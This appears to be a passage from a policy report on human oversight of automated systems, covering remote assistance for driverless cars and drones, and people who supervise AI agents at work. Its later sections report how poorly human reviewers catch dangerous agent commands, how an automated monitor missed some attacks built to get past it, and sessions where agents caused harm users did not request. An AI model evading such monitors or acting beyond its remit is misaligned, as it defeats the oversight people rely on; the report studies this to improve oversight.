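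Markey's report recommends that policymakers make remote assistance meet "clear safety benchmarks" before companies expand further, but it doesn't propose a maximum delay, response time or number of cars per assistant. It adds that cars with nobody on board need stricter safeguards than those with a safety driver. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) released the report on 31 March with a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency for vehicle safety.

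### Long shifts

*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how Aurora's assistants support driverless trucks from offices in Texas and Pittsburgh. They work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four days a week, and must leave their desks during breaks. Aurora restricts personal phones and conversation in the workspace, trains staff to recognise fatigue and promises not to punish anyone who reports it. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

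These are good precautions, but 12 hours is a long time to stay ready for a request that may come at four in the morning. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited its operators to four hours a shift in the driver's seat. An assistant's work is less continuous, so the same limit may not be necessary. California sets no limit for assistants or for remote drivers of cars, though taxi and ride-hailing drivers in the state can't drive for more than 12 hours in a day without a six-hour break.

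Liability also depends on who employs the remote assistant. California lets companies use employees or contractors and requires them to show that they can pay court judgments for injuries their vehicles cause. If an employee carelessly tells a car to enter a closed road, the company will normally be liable. US courts are generally less willing to hold a company liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. An injured person might then have to prove that the company chose, trained or supervised its contractor badly, or that the car was defective.

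### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany created a legal role for this work in 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres from outside, but doesn't steer. When the car can't continue, it must propose a manoeuvre and give the supervisor enough information to judge it. If the supervisor doesn't approve, the car must remain in a safe state or reach one.

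The supervisor must also respond to warnings about a vehicle's condition and contact the passengers if the vehicle makes an emergency stop. The law doesn't require the supervisor to watch continuously, and one person can supervise several vehicles.

A 2022 ordinance requires much higher qualifications than California does. A supervisor generally needs an engineering degree or an advanced technician's qualification in a relevant field, a suitable driving licence and training from the manufacturer. An engineer may be better at recognising a failed sensor, but the qualification is less useful for deciding whether a police officer is waving the car through. It also makes supervisors more expensive, which gives companies a reason to assign more vehicles to each one.

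Germany treats remote driving as a separate activity, with its own rules under a five-year trial that began in December 2025.

German law is clearer than California's about who pays. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company running the service, must arrange the technical supervision and is strictly liable, up to a cap, for injuries the vehicle causes. The keeper's compulsory insurance must cover the supervisor too. A victim therefore doesn't need to find out whether the software or the supervisor caused the accident.

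### Britain's licensed operator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the main duty on an organisation. If a vehicle can travel without a "user in charge" (a person on board who is in a position to take control), a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems such as a breakdown or a passenger who needs help. To get a licence, it will have to show that it is of good repute, financially sound and capable of doing the job.

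A separate body, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. One company can hold both roles. If two companies split them, they could disagree about who is responsible in a case like the school bus, where the software sent a query to the operator's employee, who gave the wrong answer. An injured person wouldn't have to wait for them to settle the dispute, because the insurer pays first.

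The Act leaves the details of the licence, including any staff requirements, to later regulations. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. It planned a separate permit scheme for small taxi and bus services so companies could start pilots from spring 2026. There is therefore no evidence yet on how well licensed operators do the job.

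Unlike an individual supervisor, an organisation can add staff, replace bad software and pay for damage. But licensing the company doesn't guarantee that each supervisor has enough time or knowledge. British regulators will have to check this through the licence conditions, whereas German law at least specifies the supervisor's qualifications.

### A ratio in China

China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that allow fully driverless taxis to use remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government agrees. The guidelines require at least one officer for every three vehicles. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 active cars would need 1,000 people on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo had in February.

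The comparison is a little unfair, because a Chinese safety officer's job is closer to monitoring than to answering occasional questions. Chinese companies also describe having many more cars per assistant. Pony.ai said in 2025 that it aimed to have one assistant for every 30 cars by the end of the year. It's unclear how these figures fit with the guidelines, though the companies may be counting a different job.

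A fixed ratio of remote staff to cars is easy to enforce and prevents a company from saving money by leaving one person with hundreds of cars. But the right ratio changes with the software. Three cars may be too many for one person in the first week of a trial, yet after two good years the same person may be able to handle more. A regulator could start with a strict ratio and relax it as a company shows that its staff respond quickly and correctly, much as Utah loosens its oversight of AI prescribing.

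### Drones without a pilot

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a larger change for drones. Under its current Part 107 rules, a certified remote pilot is in charge of each commercial flight and normally has to keep the drone in sight. A company that wants to deliver parcels across a city needs a waiver or other special approval.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new set of rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Responsibility would move from the pilot to the company, which would need a permit or, for larger or riskier operations, a certificate. The company would appoint people to two new jobs:

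- An **operations supervisor** would be responsible for the safety and security of all the company's flights under the rule, and for the staff involved.
- A **flight coordinator** would oversee particular flights and step in when necessary.

Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The company would train them, and the government would run security checks on them. A coordinator generally wouldn't fly the drone by hand, but could give it simple commands, such as "land" or "return". This makes the job closer to a remote assistant's than a remote driver's, although a drone, unlike a car, can't pull over and wait for an answer.

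The proposal would limit a company with a delivery permit to 100 active drones. To fly more, it would need a certificate, which involves closer scrutiny and a formal safety management system. The cap limits the total risk but, like Waymo's 43 cars per assistant, is little guide to how many drones one coordinator can safely handle.

A June 2025 executive order called for a final rule within 240 days, or by early February 2026. The FAA missed that date, as it had reopened comments in January on how drones and other aircraft should avoid each other. The final rule may define the two jobs differently, and until it takes effect, companies still need individual approvals.

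Suppose a delivery drone flies into a greenhouse because of a software fault. Under Part 107, the FAA could suspend the remote pilot's certificate, even if the pilot had little chance to prevent the crash. Under the proposal, the FAA could act against the company's permit. That is fairer, because the company chooses the software and decides how many drones each coordinator oversees. The greenhouse's owner would still have to claim compensation under state law.

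The operations supervisor could still become the new person to blame. A supervisor who is responsible for every flight needs the authority to ground the fleet, even when that delays deliveries.

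## People who supervise agents inside companies

Many people who supervise AI agents inside companies seem to have no job title or list of duties for this work, unlike the operations supervisor in the FAA's drone proposal, who would have both. They are programmers, accountants or managers who took on the work when their employer started using agents.

### A supervisor's working day

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer service manager supervises it. In the morning she sets its task and permissions. It can read orders and refund up to £100 by itself, but it can't change a customer's bank details. During the day she approves or rejects larger refunds and deals with exceptions, such as a customer whose photo shows a different product from the one on the order. Before going home she reads the log and sees that the agent has refunded one customer three times for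 the same parcel. She stops the agent, then has to find out whether it has overpaid anyone else and get somebody to answer the customers who are still waiting.

The best evidence on how people do this work comes from software companies, where a programmer normally reviews a colleague's proposed change (a pull request) before it goes into the product. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) asked developers how AI had changed this. When an AI system comments on a pull request, 89% check whether its comments are valid, and 57% use them to understand the change. A quarter use AI to decide which parts of a change deserve most attention. Only 14% have agents assign work to other review agents. Checking an AI system's work is therefore already normal for these developers, but running a team of agents is still unusual. Almost all of them had used AI in code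 review, so the figures may be too high for programmers in general.

Some people already supervise several agents at once. In *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, Sverker Janson, who directs a centre for applied AI at the Swedish research institute RISE, which produced the work, mentions having seven agents open in separate windows. His colleague Laurynas Adomaitis thinks this is a poor way to work because the windows don't show what each agent is doing, how far it has got or how its work relates to the others'. The shop manager with seven refund agents and seven logs would have a similar problem.

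There is much less evidence about supervisors outside software. Programmers are an unusually favourable case because they can generally read, test and undo what the agent has written.

### Recognition for builders

China officially recognized AI agent developers on 9 September 2026, when its Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security and other departments added 11 occupations and 23 job types to the national classification. A job type is a specialty within an existing occupation. 吴 (2026), in *反映新技术发展方向 具身智能机器人应用技术员等11个新职业正式发布*, makes clear that AI agent developer is one of the 23 job types, although some English reports could give the impression that it is a new occupation.

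The job type belongs to the occupation "generative AI system application operator", according to 闪电新闻's *新群像来了｜智能体开发员* (2026). The work is mainly designing, training and improving AI systems, although the title could also describe someone who runs them (中国劳动保障报's *八部委新政落地，这些新职业迎风口* (2026)). The Chinese software industry's standard for agent specialists, 中国软件行业协会's *AI智能体应用开发工程师能力评价标准* (2026), also covers the competence of development engineers.

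Recognition makes people in the new jobs eligible for national support measures, according to Xinhua's *China set to unveil 12 new occupations* (2026), published before the list was final. The ministry will also write national standards for the new occupations to guide training and assessment (Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles*, 2026). It is less clear whether agent developers will get their own standard, since theirs isn't a new occupation. The ministry hopes the update will match training more closely to what employers need (Li's *China's latest job classification update highlights digital and green professions*, 2026).

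None of the new jobs named in these reports consists of supervising agents, and no country seems to license that work in general. A few countries have defined a similar job in one industry. Germany has a technical supervisor for driverless vehicles, and in the US, a broker's employee must register to monitor a trading algorithm. The EU's AI Act will require companies to assign competent overseers to high-risk systems, but it doesn't define the job.

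A builder and an overseer need some of the same knowledge, and in a small firm they may be the same person. But a builder who reviews their own agent has a motive to believe it works. A shop manager can oversee a refund agent without knowing how to train a model, but she needs to know what a fraudulent refund request looks like, and a standard for agent developers is unlikely to cover that.

### How many approvals one person can handle

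Suppose an agent requests 40 approvals an hour and each takes two minutes to review properly. A reviewer who never takes a break can handle only 30 an hour, so one person cannot keep up with one agent. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 80 requests are waiting, and clearing them would take another two hours and 40 minutes.

The company could hire more reviewers, but it would need four for every three agents, which would probably cost more than the agents save. It could also let reviewers work faster, but a reviewer supervising three agents would have 30 seconds per request and could not examine each action closely before approving it.

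Most companies will therefore want people to review fewer requests. They can pick requests at random or use software to flag the risky ones. To compare the two methods, suppose an agent makes 1,600 requests in a 40-hour week, of which 16, or one in 100, are harmful. Suppose also that the software flags a tenth of all requests, including 90% of the harmful ones.

| What a person reviews | Minutes per agent per hour | Agents one reviewer can cover | Harmful requests a person sees, out of 16 a week |
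|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 80 | Less than one | 16, with enough reviewers |
| A random tenth | 8 | 7 | 1 or 2 |
| Flagged requests | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| Flagged requests and a random 5% of the rest | 12 | 5 | 14 |

Reviewing a random 10% of an agent's requests is a poor way to stop harm, because the agent carries out the other 90% without review. But it gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agent goes wrong, including in ways nobody expected.

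Flagging stops far more harm for the same effort, but it misses harmful actions that look routine. If the shop's software flags only refunds above £100, a fraudster can ask for £60 twenty times without being flagged. A rule that adds up refunds per customer would catch this.

The last row of the table combines the two methods so that the company can find out what its flags miss, though only slowly. In the example, fewer than two harmful requests a week go unflagged, so a 5% sample would include one about every 12 weeks. A company with 50 similar agents could pool their samples and find several a week.

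One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* decides how closely to supervise agents by who their work affects. He lets three or four agents work alone on his own code, but goes back to checking by hand when the work touches other teams. This is one customer's account, published by the company that sells the agent, but the rule is sensible and easy to remember.

RISE's Adomaitis describes an experiment in which several agents worked for two weeks on a large piece of software. The agents got stuck in loops when every step needed full validation, and they finished only after they were allowed to leave some errors for later. Leaving errors for later makes sense for code that nobody is using yet, but not for the refund agent, because the shop may never get back money refunded by mistake.

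### What reviewers catch

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful request they see. Recent evidence suggests that they miss most of them.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so users could accept nearly all of them even if they read each one. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which may mean they read plans more carefully. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as the choice of design.

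Anthropic tested people's attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The share fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. At two minutes per request, a reviewer would reach the fiftieth in an hour and 40 minutes.

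Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Using both would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

These figures come from Anthropic, which published them to justify a change to its own product. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user chose otherwise. Previously, the agent asked before each action by default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than an engineer connected to a live database would be. But even if such an engineer caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, almost half would still get through.

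Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. An AI model also graded the sessions.

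In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, auto mode missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the experiment if such reviews are rare enough for people to stay alert.

Psychologists found the same problem in aviation long before AI agents existed. In flight simulator studies cited in the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, professional pilots made errors in about 55% of cases where the automation was wrong, even though the information they needed to notice was in front of them. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students doing a simulated flight task with a monitoring aid that was usually right missed 41% of the events it failed to report. Students without the aid missed only 3%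 of the same events.

### When output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked code review at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company met its target. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI tools, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting them with that of coworkers in the same months. They attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to the tools. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at once, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of it was due to AI.

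Because there were also more developers, the total number of pull requests tripled. The number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

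Human reviewers therefore spent most of their extra effort on approvals without comment. A reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment, so the fall in written comments is only a rough sign of less scrutiny.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. The company may have wasted a lot of its programmers' time on reviews that found little, or the damage may be of a kind that doesn't lead to a quick revert, such as a fault that leaks data slowly or code that nobody will understand in two years. He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but can't rule out slower damage. The number of reverts per developer still rose by about 40%, which was less than the rise in output but enough to create extra work for whoever deals with the failures.

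The company was a favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code, so other firms may see smaller gains. But public code from AI developers shows a similar pattern in review, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI use, but this gap disappears when the paper weights the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

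The rate fell below 30% for people the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently because they run many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so agents can explain only part of the difference between them and everyone else.

He and his colleagues advise companies to plan their capacity to review code as carefully as their capacity to write it. A company should set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep a record of code that nobody has read. Keeping that record takes little effort, and an investigator could use it to decide where to look first after a failure.

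### Overseers who lose the skill they need

Reviewers may also get worse at recognising mistakes. The World Economic Forum article, which gives its author's own view, argues that people keep the skill to oversee a system by doing the same work that the system takes over. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI. Omissions are harder to spot than bad clauses, and the lawyer may lose the sense of what a contract should contain. As the AI improves, the company delegates more to it and the lawyer drafts less, so oversight can weaken.

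The argument is plausible, but the article doesn't measure any loss of skill. Some evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth fell from 28% before the clinics started using AI to 22% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients could explain part of the drop.

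The article proposes three remedies:

- Rules should require overseers to demonstrate that they can overrule the system, rather than just requiring somebody to be present.
- Employers should make staff practise without AI, as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot.
- Public institutions should train people who can explain what a model does to those who have to hold it to account.

Practice is the most concrete of these, but it is expensive. Suppose the lawyer takes four hours to draft a contract and half an hour to review an AI draft. Ten reviews take five hours, but if the lawyer drafts one of the ten contracts from scratch, the total rises to eight and a half hours, 70% more. A law firm competing on price won't do this voluntarily unless its clients or insurers ask for it. IMDA already advises companies in Singapore to keep employees practising their core skills, but doesn't require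 it.

Practice may also not be enough. According to the article, experts with PhDs answer about 65% of the questions on a well-known science test correctly, while the leading model scores about 94%. If an expert overruled that model whenever they disagreed, the final answers would be right only about 65% of the time. An overseer needs to know which kinds of question the model gets wrong, or to have information that the model lacks. The shop manager can still phone the warehouse to ask whether a parcel came back, however good the agent is at reading emails.

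The article suggests asking whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. This is a good question for a hospital or a power grid, where people must take over when the system fails. For the refund agent, it would be more useful to test whether the manager notices when the agent is wrong.

### One accountable person and a whole system

*What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (BCG, 2025) reports that 69% of executives surveyed by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG agreed that holding agentic AI accountable requires new management approaches. The management scholar Thomas Davenport doubts that current oversight achieves much. Shimabukuro (2026) summarizes his view, from a video interview in June, as human oversight "becoming performative".

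In September 2026, an expert panel assembled by the same two organisations advised companies to name an accountable human and to govern the whole system. Both recommendations are reasonable, but they are in tension.

Naming one person to be responsible for an agent can help because, when responsibility is shared, often nobody acts. For example, different OpenAI staff dealt with the warning signs in May and July before the Hugging Face intrusion, and someone responsible for those agents throughout might have connected the signs. Employees also know whom to call when an agent misbehaves, and the person named has a reason to ask awkward questions before the agent goes live.

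The case for governing the whole system is that one person rarely controls everything that can go wrong. Suppose the shop names the customer service manager as accountable for its refund agent. The finance department then raises the refund limit to £500, the IT department connects the agent to a second payment account, and the supplier switches to a new model over a weekend. On Monday the agent pays out £40,000 to fraudsters. The manager made none of these decisions and may not have heard about them, but she could easily end up taking the blame for the company, as the nearest human often does when automation fails.

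A company can reduce this tension by making sure that whoever is accountable for an agent has the power to control it. If that person is a manager, nobody should be able to change the agent's limits, connections or model without her agreement, and she should be able to stop it without asking permission. She also needs enough staff to review what it does. If the company won't give her these powers, it should make someone who already has them accountable instead, which will often mean a director.

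It also helps to separate the duty to supervise the agent from the duty to pay for the losses it causes. Even if the manager ignored alerts for a week and deserves discipline, the shop should bear the £40,000 loss. The shop also needs to record who in the finance and IT departments made each decision. If it records only who approved the refunds, an investigation will tend to stop at that person, and the £500 limit may still be in place when the agent restarts.
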